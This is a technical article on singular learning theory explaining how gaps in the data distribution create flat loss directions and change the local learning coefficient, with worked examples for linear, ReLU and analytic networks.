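# Loss-landscape degeneracy caused by the data distribution rather than by the network's computation

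## The learning coefficient and how the data enters it

A neural network computes its output from an input x and a long list of adjustable numbers w, called its parameters or weights. Training changes w to reduce the loss, which measures how badly the network's outputs fit the data. Most trained networks have flat directions, along which w can move with little or no change in the loss. Some come from the architecture and others from the particular solution that training found, but some exist only because of the data. For example, if one component of x is zero throughout the data, the weights that multiply it can take any value without changing the loss.

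Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics, deals with such flatness. Sumio Watanabe developed it for models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. It summarizes the flatness around a solution in one number, the learning coefficient. Researchers in AI alignment, which tries to ensure that AI systems try to do what people want, use this number because they hope to infer a network's internal structure from the geometry of its loss. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that structure in the data shapes the loss, that the loss steers training towards certain internal mechanisms, and that those mechanisms determine how the network behaves on unfamiliar inputs. Two networks can score equally well on the training distribution and still work differently inside, so ordinary testing cannot tell them apart. A geometric measurement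 might, provided it responds to the mechanism and not merely to gaps in the data.

### The loss as an average over inputs

Let q(x) be the data distribution, the probability distribution from which inputs come. Its support is the set of inputs it can produce. Each input arrives with a target y, and the model assigns that target a probability p(y|x, w). The population loss is the average negative log-probability of the target,

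L(w) = −E[log p(y|x, w)],

where the average runs over inputs from q(x) and targets from q(y|x). Training itself sees only n examples and works with the average over those, L_n(w). The learning coefficient belongs to L, the loss one would have with unlimited data.

Regression makes the role of q(x) easy to see. Suppose the target equals a network output f(x, w) plus Gaussian noise of variance one, and suppose some setting w* reproduces the true relation exactly. (Statisticians then call the truth realisable.) The excess loss at any other w is

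K(w) = L(w) − L(w*) = ½ ∫ ‖f(x, w) − f(x, w*)‖² q(x) dx.

Inputs to which q gives no probability contribute nothing to this integral, however much the two functions disagree there. Because the integrand is never negative, K(w) can be zero only if the two functions agree throughout the support of q (assuming their outputs vary continuously with x). So at a perfect fit, moving w along a curve of constant loss never changes the network's outputs on inputs in the support, but it may change its outputs on other inputs.

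The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters. For a direction v in parameter space, vᵀHv is the curvature of the loss along v. If this curvature is positive at a minimum, the loss rises quadratically along v. If it is zero, v is called degenerate, and the loss along v may be exactly constant or may rise more slowly than a quadratic, as w⁴ does near w = 0.

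### Flatness as a volume exponent

The learning coefficient comes from a counting question: how many parameters are almost as good as the best one? Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, take a minimum w*, draw a small ball around it in which no parameter has lower loss, and consider the parameters in the ball whose loss exceeds L(w*) by less than a tolerance ε. Let V(ε) be the volume of that set. As ε shrinks to zero the volume follows a power law,

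V(ε) ~ c·ε^λ,

and the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, or LLC, at w*. In some cases a factor (−log ε)^(m−1) multiplies the right-hand side, with a whole number m that goes by the name of multiplicity. Watanabe's original, global learning coefficient is the same exponent with the whole parameter space in place of the ball. A small λ means that the volume shrinks slowly, so that good parameters remain plentiful even at a strict tolerance. There is also a reading in bits: as Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, point out, λ is roughly the number of extra bits one needs to specify a parameter when one halves an already small error.

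Classical statistics deals with regular models, in which different parameters give different distributions and the Fisher information matrix is positive definite. For the regression model above, this matrix equals the Hessian of K at w*, so the loss curves upward from its minimum in every direction. The set where the loss stays below ε is an ellipsoid whose axes are all proportional to √ε. With d parameters, its volume is therefore proportional to ε^(d/2), and λ = d/2. The amount of curvature affects only the constant c.

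Two small cases show what changes when a direction goes flat. Let there be two parameters, each between −1 and 1.

If K = w₁² + w₂², the region where K < ε is a disc of radius √ε. Its area is πε, so λ = 1, which is d/2 for d = 2.

If K = w₁² instead, the second parameter has no effect. The condition then holds on a strip of width 2√ε that runs the full length of the square. Its area is 4√ε, so λ = ½. Tightening the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 removes 99 per cent of the disc's area but only 90 per cent of the strip's.

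The second case generalises. If the excess loss is a weighted sum of squares in d′ of the d coordinates and does not depend on the others, then λ = d′/2, half the number of coordinates that affect the loss. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) shows this and calls such models minimally singular.

Neural networks are not usually this simple. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) works through K = w₁²w₂², which is minimized along two crossing lines. The volume near the origin scales as ε^(1/2)·log(1/ε), so λ = ½ with multiplicity 2. For K = w₁²w₂⁴, Lau and colleagues give λ = ¼. The Hessian at the origin is the zero matrix in both cases, so second derivatives alone cannot distinguish them. Counting the Hessian's zero eigenvalues therefore gives the wrong λ for both functions, although it gives the right one for the strip.

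The exponent has another advantage over curvature. Lau and colleagues prove that λ stays the same under any smooth and smoothly invertible change of parameters that preserves the loss. Flatness measures based on the Hessian lack this invariance, since rescaling the weights around a hidden unit can make a minimum look sharper or flatter without changing the function the network computes.

### Free energy and effective parameters

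What earns λ a place in statistics, as opposed to geometry, is a formula of Watanabe's. Choose a prior φ(w), a probability density that expresses which parameters are plausible before any data arrive. The free energy of a neighbourhood B of w* is

F_n = −log ∫_B exp(−n L_n(w)) φ(w) dw,

and a low value means that the region as a whole accounts well for the data. Under Watanabe's conditions, for large n,

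F_n = n L_n(w*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a remainder that stays bounded in probability.

In a regular model the second term is (d/2) log n, so each parameter adds (1/2) log n. In a singular model λ replaces d/2, which is why people interpret 2λ as the effective number of parameters.

One can check the coefficient in the two small cases by replacing the sample loss with K and the prior with a constant. For K = w₁² + w₂², the integral is close to π/n, and its negative logarithm is log n minus a constant. For K = w₁², the integral is close to 2√(π/n), and its negative logarithm is ½ log n minus a constant, so w₂, which does not affect K here, adds nothing to the coefficient.

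The learning coefficient λ also determines, to leading order, the expected error on new inputs from the same distribution, which is λ/n when predictions are averaged over the posterior (the prior reweighted by how well each parameter fits the data). Murfet and colleagues stress that 2λ need not be a whole number, but they regard it as the only geometrically meaningful count of the parameters near a solution.

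The alignment argument draws on the trade-off between the first two terms. In an invented example that leaves out the smaller terms, one region has a simpler solution, and another has a more complex solution whose loss is 0.01 lower and whose λ is 5 higher. At n = 1,000, the loss gap contributes 10 to the difference in free energy and the λ gap contributes about 35, so the posterior favours the simpler solution. At n = 10,000, the contributions are 100 and about 46, so the posterior favours the more complex one. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry about cases where the simpler solution is a misaligned shortcut.

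The theorem concerns Bayesian inference, but real networks are trained by gradient descent, and Levine lists the connection between the two as an open problem. The formula also needs technical conditions that hold automatically when the model can represent the true distribution exactly. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable these conditions are for real data. Nobody can compute λ by hand for large networks, so researchers estimate it by sampling parameters near w*.

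### Where the data enters

The input distribution sits inside the Fisher information matrix. For the regression model, the Hessian of K at w* satisfies

vᵀHv = ∫ ‖∇_v f(x, w*)‖² q(x) dx,

where ∇_v f is the directional derivative of the output, the rate at which the network's answer on x changes as the weights move along v. The integrand is a square, so the integral vanishes only if the derivative does wherever q puts probability. A regression model is therefore degenerate at w along v exactly when ∇_v f(x, w) = 0 for all x in the support of q. (If the derivative jumps as x varies, as it can in a ReLU network, "all" weakens to "all except a set of probability zero".)

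The condition applies only to inputs that occur. It can hold because the derivative is zero on every possible input, or because the inputs where it would be non-zero never occur. H is the same in both cases.

Take the linear model y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and write u₁ and u₂ for the distances of the two weights from their true values. Then

K = ½ E[(u₁x₁ + u₂x₂)²].

If x₁ and x₂ vary independently around zero, the loss is a bowl in both coordinates and λ = 1. If x₂ is always zero, the loss reduces to ½ E[x₁²] u₁², the strip from before, and λ = ½. The derivative of the output with respect to w₂ is x₂, which is zero at every input in the support, so data from this distribution cannot determine whether w₂ is 0 or 1,000. On the input (0, 1), the outputs for these two values differ by 1,000. The same happens, in rotated coordinates, whenever the inputs lie in a proper subspace.

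The learning coefficient λ of a regular model does not depend on the data distribution, provided that the distribution leaves the model regular. Murfet and colleagues state that λ depends only on the model and the prior in regular models, but also on the truth in singular ones. Lau and colleagues likewise note that the exponent depends on the data distribution, "in contrast to the regular case". Both statements are correct, but they take regularity as given, and whether a model is regular depends partly on q(x). The linear model in this example is regular when its inputs vary in both coordinates and neither input is an exact multiple of the other. Under those conditions, stretching, tilting or correlating the inputs changes c but leaves λ at 1. If x₂ is always zero, the model is no longer regular.

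The true relation q(y|x) between inputs and targets affects λ separately from the input distribution. Consider f(x, w) = w₁w₂²x with inputs scaled so that E[x²] = 2. If the true slope is t, then K = (w₁w₂² − t)². For t = 1, the perfect solutions form smooth curves, the loss rises quadratically away from them, and λ = ½. For t = 0, the loss is w₁²w₂⁴, and λ at the origin is ¼. With the same architecture and inputs, a larger volume of parameters nearly fits the simpler target. This is consistent with the pattern Murfet and colleagues describe, that λ increases as the true relation becomes more complex relative to the model. If x is always zero, the loss is constant for every t, so the volume of parameters within a given loss tolerance does not shrink as the tolerance does, and λ = 0.

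The prior matters least of the three, because it doesn't affect the exponent as long as it is smooth and positive around w*.

### Two questions about a flat direction

The value of λ alone does not identify why it is below d/2. To distinguish the possible causes, we can ask whether a flat direction would still be flat if a wider range of inputs occurred, and whether this kind of flatness exists at every setting of the weights or only at some.

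| Kind of flatness | Flat on a wider range of inputs? | Present at every setting of the weights? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic symmetry | Yes | Yes | Rescaling a ReLU unit |
| Computation-induced degeneracy | Yes | No | A hidden unit with outgoing weights of zero |
| Data-induced degeneracy | No | Sometimes | w₂ when x₂ is always zero |

A ReLU unit outputs its weighted input when that is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying the unit's incoming weights by a positive number g and dividing its outgoing weights by g leaves the network's function unchanged. This holds for every input and every setting of the weights, and it follows from the architecture alone.

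The second row depends on the weights that training reached. Levine's example is a weight matrix with a column of zeros. The column multiplies the corresponding hidden unit's output by zero, so the weights leading into that unit can change without affecting the network's output. This holds for any input, as long as every entry in the column is zero.

In the linear model with x₂ = 0 in every example, the loss is flat in w₂ at every setting of w₁ and w₂. Someone who asked only the second question would classify this direction as a symmetry. That would be a mistake, because adding a single example with x₂ = 1 would make the loss depend on w₂. The question about inputs therefore has to come first.

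The two non-generic kinds of degeneracy can look identical on the data. A ReLU unit max(0, ax + b) with a = 0 and b = −1 outputs zero for every real number x, and still does if b changes to another negative value, so its flatness in b is computation-induced. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, cite this unit as a case that rescaling and permuting units cannot explain. If instead a = 1 and b = −2, and all inputs lie between −1 and 1, the output is again zero and small changes to b have no effect. This flatness is data-induced, because an input of 3 would give a nonzero output.

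The same survey distinguishes functional symmetries, which preserve the output on all inputs and at all weights, from data-dependent symmetries, which need only preserve it on a given batch of inputs. Every functional symmetry also counts as data-dependent, so the category is broader than data-induced degeneracy, which requires the flatness to fail on some inputs outside the data's support.

It is also wider because a batch is only a finite sample from the distribution. In *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2026) construct an explicit family of data-dependent symmetries for a network with one hidden layer. Given a batch of k inputs and more than k hidden units, they pick k units whose activations on the batch form an invertible matrix. They then change the weights of all the other units arbitrarily and solve for the outgoing weights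 of the chosen k that restore the original outputs. With H hidden units, n input coordinates and m outputs, this gives (H − k)(m + n) free dimensions. For example, a network with 5 inputs, 100 hidden units and one output has 600 weights, and a batch of ten examples leaves 540 dimensions free. Most of that freedom exists because the batch is small, and adding examples from q(x) can remove it. In the linear model, w₂ stays free however many examples are added, because x₂ is zero in every example drawn from q(x). Only flatness that persists over the whole distribution is flatness of the population loss L, so only that kind lowers λ.

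## Exact results when inputs fill only part of the input space

When every input lies in a subspace, one can calculate the effect on λ exactly. Linear regression is the simplest case, and a change of coordinates extends the result to the first layer of any network.

### Linear regression

Let the input x have d components and the output m components. The model is y = Wx plus Gaussian noise of variance one, and some matrix W* gives the true relation. Write Δ = W − W*, and let S = E[xxᵀ] be the input covariance, the matrix of average products of input components (uncentred, so the mean stays in). The excess loss is

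K(W) = ½ E‖Δx‖² = ½ tr(ΔSΔᵀ).

The matrix S has d perpendicular eigenvectors v₁, …, v_d of length one. Its eigenvalue s_j equals the average of (v_j·x)², so s_j is zero exactly when the inputs never have a component along v_j. Suppose S has rank r, which means that r of the eigenvalues are positive. Then

K(W) = ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ sⱼ (δᵢ·vⱼ)²,

where δᵢ is the ith row of Δ, i runs over the m outputs, and j runs over the r eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues. This is a weighted sum of mr squares, and the other m(d − r) coordinates of W do not appear in it. Hence λ = mr/2, which is r/2 for each output.

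Algebraic theory gives the same value. In *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis*, Drton, Gross and colleagues (2025) find that a linear subspace of codimension c has a real log canonical threshold of c. This threshold is the algebraic geometer's version of λ, and in their convention it equals 2λ, as Graziani (2026) points out in *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities*. The perfect solutions W form an affine subspace of codimension mr, so again λ = mr/2.

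An input direction with variance 0.000001 adds ½ to λ for each output, the same as a direction with variance 1. The two behave very differently at realistic sample sizes, as discussed in a later section.

With an intercept, the model is y = Wx + b, and b acts as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1. The relevant rank is then that of the uncentered covariance of (x, 1), which is one more than the dimension of the smallest affine subspace (a linear subspace that may be shifted away from the origin) containing the inputs. For example, a variable with three categories can be coded as three indicators, exactly one of which equals 1. Without an intercept, the model has three weights, the rank is 3, and λ = 3/2. Adding an intercept gives a fourth parameter but leaves λ at 3/2, because raising the intercept and lowering all three weights by the same amount doesn't change any prediction.

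### The first layer of any network

Now let the inputs lie in an r-dimensional affine subspace of R^d. Each input then has the form x = c + Uz, where c is a fixed vector, U is a d × r matrix with linearly independent columns, and z is a list of r numbers. If the first layer has h units and computes Wx + b before applying its activation function, then

Wx + b = (WU)z + (Wc + b).

The later layers receive x only through this vector. The loss therefore depends on W and b only through the h × r matrix WU and the h numbers Wc + b.

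Let V be a d × (d − r) matrix whose columns, together with those of U, form a basis of R^d. The entries of WU, WV and Wc + b give new coordinates for W and b, related to the old ones by an invertible linear map. In these coordinates, the loss does not depend on the h(d − r) entries of WV. As a function of the other coordinates, it is exactly the loss of a network with r inputs z, first-layer weights WU, first-layer biases Wc + b, and the same later layers.

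Neither free coordinates nor an invertible change of coordinates affects the exponent, so the local learning coefficient of the d-input network equals that of the r-input network at the corresponding solution.

The derivation does not depend on the activation function, the depth of the network, or the form of the loss, and it does not require that the network can represent the truth. It holds at every setting of the weights, including those that training would never reach. All of this flatness is still data-induced. Adding a matrix D to WV while leaving the other coordinates alone changes the first layer's pre-activation on an input c + Uz + Vs by Ds. This change is zero on the data, where s is always zero, but it can be arbitrarily large on any other input.

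Several familiar cases follow at once:

- If a feature is zero in every input, its whole column of W is free, which gives h directions.
- If a feature always equals some other constant k, one can raise its weight into a unit by t and lower that unit's bias by kt. This also gives h directions.
- If two features are always equal, one can raise the weight on one of them and lower the weight on the other, again once for each unit.

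In a set of images where 60 pixels are black in every picture, a first layer with 100 units would have 6,000 free weights.

In the second case, the count depends on whether the first layer has biases. Without them, a feature that always equals 1 acts as a bias, so its weights are not free. The count then uses the dimension of the smallest linear subspace that contains the inputs, which is r + 1 if the affine subspace does not contain the origin.

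The argument also requires that the entries of W vary independently and are used nowhere else. A convolutional layer applies the same few weights at every position in an image, so a pixel that is always black does not free any weights that also act on other pixels. In a language model, the first layer stores a vector for each token (a word or piece of a word), and if a token never occurs as an input, its vector is free. But some models also use that vector at the output to score the token as a possible continuation, and then the loss depends on it.

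### A two-layer linear network with ten inputs

The reduction shows that two learning coefficients are equal but doesn't give their value. Exact values are available for networks without activation functions. One example is y = BAx plus noise, with 10 inputs, 2 hidden units and 2 outputs. A is 2 × 10 and B is 2 × 2, so the network has 24 parameters. In this example, the true matrix T = B\*A\* has rank one.

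Statisticians know this model as reduced-rank regression, because the number of hidden units limits the rank of BA. Miki Aoyagi and Sumio Watanabe derived its learning coefficients in 2005, as *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* (2013) records. Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, gives the formula for any number of linear layers. One subtracts the rank of the target from each layer's width and selects a set of comparatively small remainders M₁, …, M_{ℓ+1} according to a fixed rule. For a target of rank one, and apart from a rounding term that vanishes in both cases below,

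λ = (inputs + outputs − 1)/2 + (ΣMⱼ)²/(4ℓ) − (ΣMⱼ²)/4.

With 10 inputs, the remainders are 1, 1 and 9, and the rule selects the two 1s, so ℓ = 1. The formula gives 11/2 + 4/4 − 2/4 = 6.

Suppose instead that the inputs fill a 3-dimensional subspace through the origin and T still has rank one on it. The first-layer reduction frees 2 × (10 − 3) = 14 of the 24 parameters and leaves a network with 3 inputs. The remainders are now 1, 1 and 2, the rule selects all three, and ℓ = 2. The formula gives 4/2 + 16/8 − 6/4 = 2.5.

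Both values can be checked with an elementary calculation. Near the solutions with the smallest λ, one can choose coordinates in which K equals, up to constant factors, a sum of 11 squares plus b²‖a‖², where b is a single number and a is a vector of nine numbers. The squares contribute 11/2 to λ. The product contributes ½, because the condition b²‖a‖² < ε confines b to an interval of width proportional to √ε and hardly restricts a. Aoyagi proves that the coefficients of terms in separate variables add, so the total is 6. With 3 inputs there are 4 squares and a has two entries, which gives 2 + ½ = 2.5. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) derives an upper bound by a different method, which also gives 6 and 2.5. *Learning under Singularity* (2024) applies the formula itself to a network with 3 inputs, 3 hidden units, 4 outputs and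 a target of rank three. The formula gives 6, while the numerical estimate is 6.329.

Restricting the inputs to the subspace frees 14 parameters but lowers λ by only 3.5, from 6 to 2.5, not by 7 (half for each parameter). Both values of λ come from solutions at which B is singular (not invertible), so one combination of the two hidden units has no effect on the output. The weights leading into that combination are flat on any data. Seven of the 14 freed directions were already flat for this reason, so only the other seven lower λ.

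| | Inputs fill 10 dimensions | Inputs fill a 3-dimensional subspace |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters on which the loss depends | 24 | 10 |
| λ at solutions with singular B | 6 | 2.5 |
| λ at solutions with invertible B | 10 | 3 |

At a solution with invertible B, small changes to A can move BA in any direction, so K rises quadratically in all 20 entries of BA and λ = 10. When the inputs lie in the subspace, K depends on only 6 entries, so λ falls by the full 7, to 3. The global learning coefficient is the smallest of the local ones, so the published formula gives the values for singular B. A training run may end at a solution with either invertible or singular B.

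In this example, if T is zero on the whole subspace, the formula gives 2 instead of 2.5. If both layers have biases, Aoyagi's result adds half the number of outputs, so the values become 7 and 3.5. These values also hold if the subspace is shifted. Without biases, inputs from a shifted subspace span four dimensions, and λ = 3.

All of these calculations apply the formula only after reducing the inputs to coordinates in which they vary in every direction. Papers state this requirement differently. *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (2024) assumes that the input components are statistically independent. Kurumadani requires only that no linear combination of them is always zero, which is enough because S is then invertible and K lies between two constant multiples of ‖BA − T‖². Furman and Lau restate the formula for deep linear networks with inputs from "some distribution"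 and give no rank condition. Read literally, their version would assign the value 6 to the data in the 3-dimensional subspace.

### Changing how often inputs occur

Changing only the frequencies of the inputs, rather than removing some by restricting them to a subspace, leaves λ unchanged under two conditions. First, the true relation q(y|x) must stay the same, and some setting of the weights must reproduce it exactly. Second, there must be positive constants a and b such that the two input densities satisfy a·q₁(x) ≤ q₂(x) ≤ b·q₁(x) for all x.

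At each input, let k(x, w) be the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model's predictions from the truth, a measure of disagreement that is never negative. The excess loss K under either density is the average of k(x, w). Therefore

a·K₁(w) ≤ K₂(w) ≤ b·K₁(w),

{K₁ < ε/b} ⊆ {K₂ < ε} ⊆ {K₁ < ε/a},

V₁(ε/b) ≤ V₂(ε) ≤ V₁(ε/a).

The first and last volumes in the third line both shrink like ε^λ, where λ is the exponent for q₁, so the volume between them does too. It also has the same multiplicity.

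Any two continuous, strictly positive densities on the same closed and bounded region meet the second condition. Two Gaussians with different variances do not, because the ratio of their densities grows without limit in the tails. This doesn't affect λ in linear regression, where λ depends only on the rank of S.

The first condition is harder to do without. If no setting of the weights reproduces the truth, the best setting balances errors on different inputs, and changing the input frequencies can move it to a point where the loss has a different shape. Suppose there are two possible inputs, with true outputs 1 and −1, and the model predicts w² for both. If the first input has probability 0.6, the average target is 0.2. Up to a constant, the loss is then ½(w² − 0.2)², which rises quadratically from its minima at w = ±√0.2, so λ = ½. If both inputs have probability 0.5, the average target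 is zero, the loss is ½w⁴ up to a constant, and λ = ¼. So λ differs even though the two distributions have the same support and nearly the same probabilities.

The three-line proof fails here because the excess loss is no longer an average of non-negative terms. For instance, the model does better on the second input at w = 0 than at w = √0.2, but worse on the first. Exact formulas also tend not to cover this case. *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation* (2007) reports experiments on reduced-rank regression with six inputs, six outputs and a true rank of three. It gives no theoretical values for models with one or two hidden units, which cannot represent the truth.

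### Regions the data never visits

Inputs can also vary in every direction while missing a large part of the input space, for example when they all lie in a small cube. In that case, whether λ changes depends on the activation function.

Start with activation functions that are polynomials, which include the linear case. The difference f(x, w) − f(x, w*) is then a polynomial in x whose coefficients cᵢ(w) depend on the weights. Aoyagi shows that if the inputs have a positive continuous density on a set of positive volume, two positive constants α₁ and α₂ exist such that

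α₁ Σ cᵢ(w)² ≤ K(w) ≤ α₂ Σ cᵢ(w)².

In the proof, K is a quadratic form in the coefficients, and the matrix of this form contains the average products of powers of the input components. The matrix is positive definite because a nonzero polynomial cannot vanish on a set of positive volume. The sum of squares in the middle of the argument does not depend on the inputs, so data from a cube with sides of 0.01 gives the same λ as data from a cube with sides of 100, although the constants may differ enormously. Graziani's model for polynomial networks has no inputs at all, and the coefficients of the network's polynomial are observed directly, with Gaussian noise. By Aoyagi's inequality, this model gives the right λ for regression data that fill some positive volume, but it would not for data confined to a subspace. For example, if x₂ = 0 in every input, the polynomial x₂ vanishes on all the data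 and the matrix has a zero eigenvalue.

Many common activation functions, such as tanh and swish, are not polynomials but are analytic, meaning they equal their Taylor series near every point. Aoyagi remarks that the result extends to them and names the algebraic property that makes this possible, but does not write out a proof.

An analytic function that is zero on an open set is zero throughout any connected domain on which it is analytic. Weights that fit the truth perfectly on the region covered by the data therefore fit it perfectly everywhere in the domain, so the set of perfect solutions is the same for both kinds of data. This doesn't determine λ by itself, because functions with the same zeros can have different values of λ, as w² and w⁴ do.

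The exponent λ is the same whichever region of the input space the data comes from, provided that f is analytic in the inputs and the weights jointly and the inputs stay within a closed and bounded part of the domain. To prove this, we expand f(x, w) − f(x, w*) in powers of x around a point in that region. The expansion now has infinitely many coefficients cᵢ(w), but by the Noetherian property of analytic functions, all of them can be written near w* as combinations of a finite list of them, with analytic functions of w as multipliers. The same list still suffices if the centre of the expansion moves anywhere else in the connected domain. K therefore lies between constant multiples of the same finite sum of squares for every such region, which gives the same λ. Kurumadani uses the first part of this proof to show that, under mild conditions on the true weights, positive input density near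 the origin is enough to establish the linear independence conditions behind the upper bounds for networks with one hidden layer.

ReLU networks are piecewise linear, and two piecewise linear functions can agree on an interval and differ outside it. Consider

f(x) = max(0, p₁x + q₁) + max(0, p₂x + q₂)

at p₁ = p₂ = 1, q₁ = 0 and q₂ = 1. The first unit switches on at x = 0 and the second at x = −1. If the inputs spread over the interval from −2 to 2, small changes to the four parameters alter the output in four linearly independent ways, so K rises quadratically in every direction and λ = 2. If the inputs all lie between 1 and 2, both units are on for every input. Only the sums p₁ + p₂ and q₁ + q₂ affect the loss, and λ = 1. One can then raise p₁ by a small amount t and lower p₂ by t without any effect on the data, while the output at x = −½ changes by t/2. With tanh in place of the ReLU,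 the two intervals would give the same λ.

Neither unit in this example is dead. Dead units, which output zero on every input in the support, are a separate cause of flatness, and Aoyagi removes them before computing λ. Aoyagi then divides the inputs into regions by which of the remaining units are on and writes K as a sum over these regions. A region with zero probability under the data distribution adds nothing to the sum, so K lacks any constraint on the weights that only that region would have supplied.

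Neither the subspace result nor the open-set result covers curved supports. For example, inputs on the circle x₁² + x₂² = 1 span the plane, so the first-layer reduction frees no weight directions, but they have no positive density on any open set. For the model y = w₁x₁² + w₂x₂² + b, inputs that fill a disc give λ = 3/2. On the circle, x₂² equals 1 − x₁², so the prediction becomes (w₁ − w₂)x₁² + (w₂ + b) and λ = 1. Linear regression on x₁ and x₂ without an intercept has λ = 1 on both the disc and the circle, because its predictions contain no squared terms that the circle's equation could combine.

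### A finite sample

Bayesian linear regression with one output shows how flatness due to a small sample separates from flatness of the population loss as data accumulates. Give each weight an independent Gaussian prior with variance one. The exact free energy then contains the term

½ Σⱼ log(1 + n·ŝⱼ),

where ŝⱼ are the eigenvalues of the covariance of the n training inputs. An eigenvalue of zero contributes nothing, and one that settles at a positive value contributes about ½ log n once n is large.

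Inputs from one distribution over 1,000 features might fill all 1,000 dimensions, while inputs from another fill a 100-dimensional subspace. After 100 examples, both training sets have at most 100 positive eigenvalues and both training losses are flat in at least 900 directions, so the number of flat directions does not show which distribution produced the data. After 10,000 examples, the first training set has 1,000 positive eigenvalues and the second still has 100. The learning coefficient is 500 for the first distribution and 50 for the second, regardless of the number of examples.

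One can check whether the rank keeps growing as examples are added. If the inputs have a density on an r-dimensional linear subspace, the rank reaches r after r examples with probability one and then stops rising. With discrete features, the rank can level off before a rare feature has appeared. A feature that occurs in one input out of 10,000 has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from 10,000 examples. If a feature has not appeared in n examples, one can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that its probability is below about 3/n. The rank of the sample is therefore a lower bound on the rank of the population, and no finite dataset can prove that a feature never occurs.

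### How far the formulas reach

In 2024 Furman and Lau wrote that nobody had calculated the learning coefficient λ of any deep nonlinear network. Aoyagi's later formula for ReLU networks covers only one hidden layer. Kurumadani's results for analytic activation functions are also limited to one hidden layer, and they are upper bounds. For a linear network with ten inputs, ten hidden units, ten outputs and a target of zero, the bound is 50 and the true value is 37.5. The difference between the bound for full-dimensional data and the bound for data in a subspace therefore may not equal the change in λ. Kurumadani adds that discrete or degenerate inputs need separate treatment. The first-layer reduction handles inputs confined to a flat subspace, but no general formula covers discrete inputs such as text.

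The values also depend on facts about the true distribution that a practitioner does not have. *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* points out this problem for reduced-rank regression, where λ depends on the rank one is trying to determine. With natural images or text, there is little reason to think any setting of the weights reproduces the true distribution exactly. When none does, λ can be sensitive to the frequencies of inputs, as the example with outputs 1 and −1 shows.

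The first-layer reduction still holds here, because it does not require the truth to be known or realisable. For a network of any size, it identifies h(d − r) weight directions that the data leaves undetermined. It does not give how much λ would rise if the inputs filled the space, which in the ten-input example was 3.5 at some solutions and 7 at others. It also requires the inputs to lie exactly in the subspace. A little sensor noise in every pixel makes r equal to d, which leaves no exactly free directions. The reduction does not apply to later layers without modification, because their inputs are activations, and the subspace those activations occupy moves when the earlier weights change.

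## Flat directions in hidden layers, where data and network both contribute

A hidden layer receives activations, the outputs of the previous layer's units, which depend on both the data and the earlier weights. If the activations never vary in some direction, the data may lack that variation, or the earlier layers may have removed it. In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) count the resulting flat directions. They want to remove parameters that play no part in the network's algorithm, which mechanistic interpretability researchers try to recover from its weights and activations. Their counts use only the training data, so they don't show whether each direction would stay flat on other inputs.

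### The behavioural loss

Two settings of the weights can have the same training loss and still compute different functions. Training may also stop before it reaches a minimum, and the LLC exists only at a minimum. To avoid both problems, Bushnaq and colleagues measure how far the outputs move away from those of the trained network:

L_B(w) = (1/n) Σ ‖f(x, w) − f(x, w*)‖²,

where the sum runs over the n inputs of a dataset. They call this the behavioural loss. It is zero at the trained weights w*, wherever training stopped.

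When the average is taken over q(x) instead of the dataset, L_B is twice the excess loss K for a problem where the trained network is the truth. The truth is then realisable by construction, so the earlier result about input frequencies applies, and changing how often inputs occur, within fixed factors, does not change the LLC of the behavioural loss.

Bushnaq and colleagues infer that this LLC is at least as high as the one for the training loss, because zero behavioural loss is a stricter requirement than equal training loss. The inference can fail if the network fits the data imperfectly. Suppose a model outputs w² and the target is −1. The training loss ½(w² + 1)² equals ½ + w² + ½w⁴, so its minimum is at w = 0 and λ = ½. The behavioural loss relative to that minimum is w⁴, so its λ is ¼.

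*Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps* (Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann, 2021) splits the Hessian into two parts, which explains the difference. The first contains products of first derivatives of the outputs. The second contains second derivatives of the outputs multiplied by the network's errors, so it goes to zero as the errors do. The Hessian of the behavioural loss has only the first part. In the example, the first part is zero, so all the curvature of the training loss comes from the second.

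For the behavioural loss, then, the Hessian at w* is a Gram matrix, a matrix of average products of output derivatives. Take the weight matrix W between two layers, and let a(x) be the activations that W multiplies. (A constant activation of 1 takes care of the biases.) Let J(x) be the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to the pre-activations Wa(x). By the chain rule, the derivative of output k with respect to the weight from unit j to unit i is J_ki(x)·a_j(x). If we change W in the direction of a matrix D, the outputs change at the rate J(x)Da(x), and the curvature of the loss is

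2 · average of ‖J(x)Da(x)‖².

So D is flat to second order exactly when J(x)Da(x) = 0 for every input in the dataset.

### Dependent activations

The condition holds if Da(x) is already zero. If the activations satisfy a linear relation c·a(x) = 0 on every input, then Da(x) is zero for D = ucᵀ, where u is any vector with one entry per unit in the next layer. Each relation therefore gives as many flat directions as the next layer has units. The count is the same as for the first layer, with activations in place of inputs.

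The freedom is exact while the earlier weights stay fixed, because Wa(x) does not change, however large u is. If the earlier weights also change, the relation may break, and the loss may then depend on the freed weights.

Data and architecture both contribute when the inputs lie on a line through the origin. Let x = tv, where v is a fixed vector and t takes both signs. A ReLU unit without a bias computes max(0, t(w·v)), which is a multiple of max(0, t) or of max(0, −t), depending on the sign of w·v. The layer's activations therefore span at most two dimensions, however many units it has. If 100 units feed a layer of 10, their activations satisfy at least 98 independent linear relations, so the 1,000 weights between the layers can change in at least 980 independent directions without affecting the second layer's output on these inputs. If no layer has biases, every later layer also spans at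 most two dimensions, because each of its units computes a combination of the same two functions.

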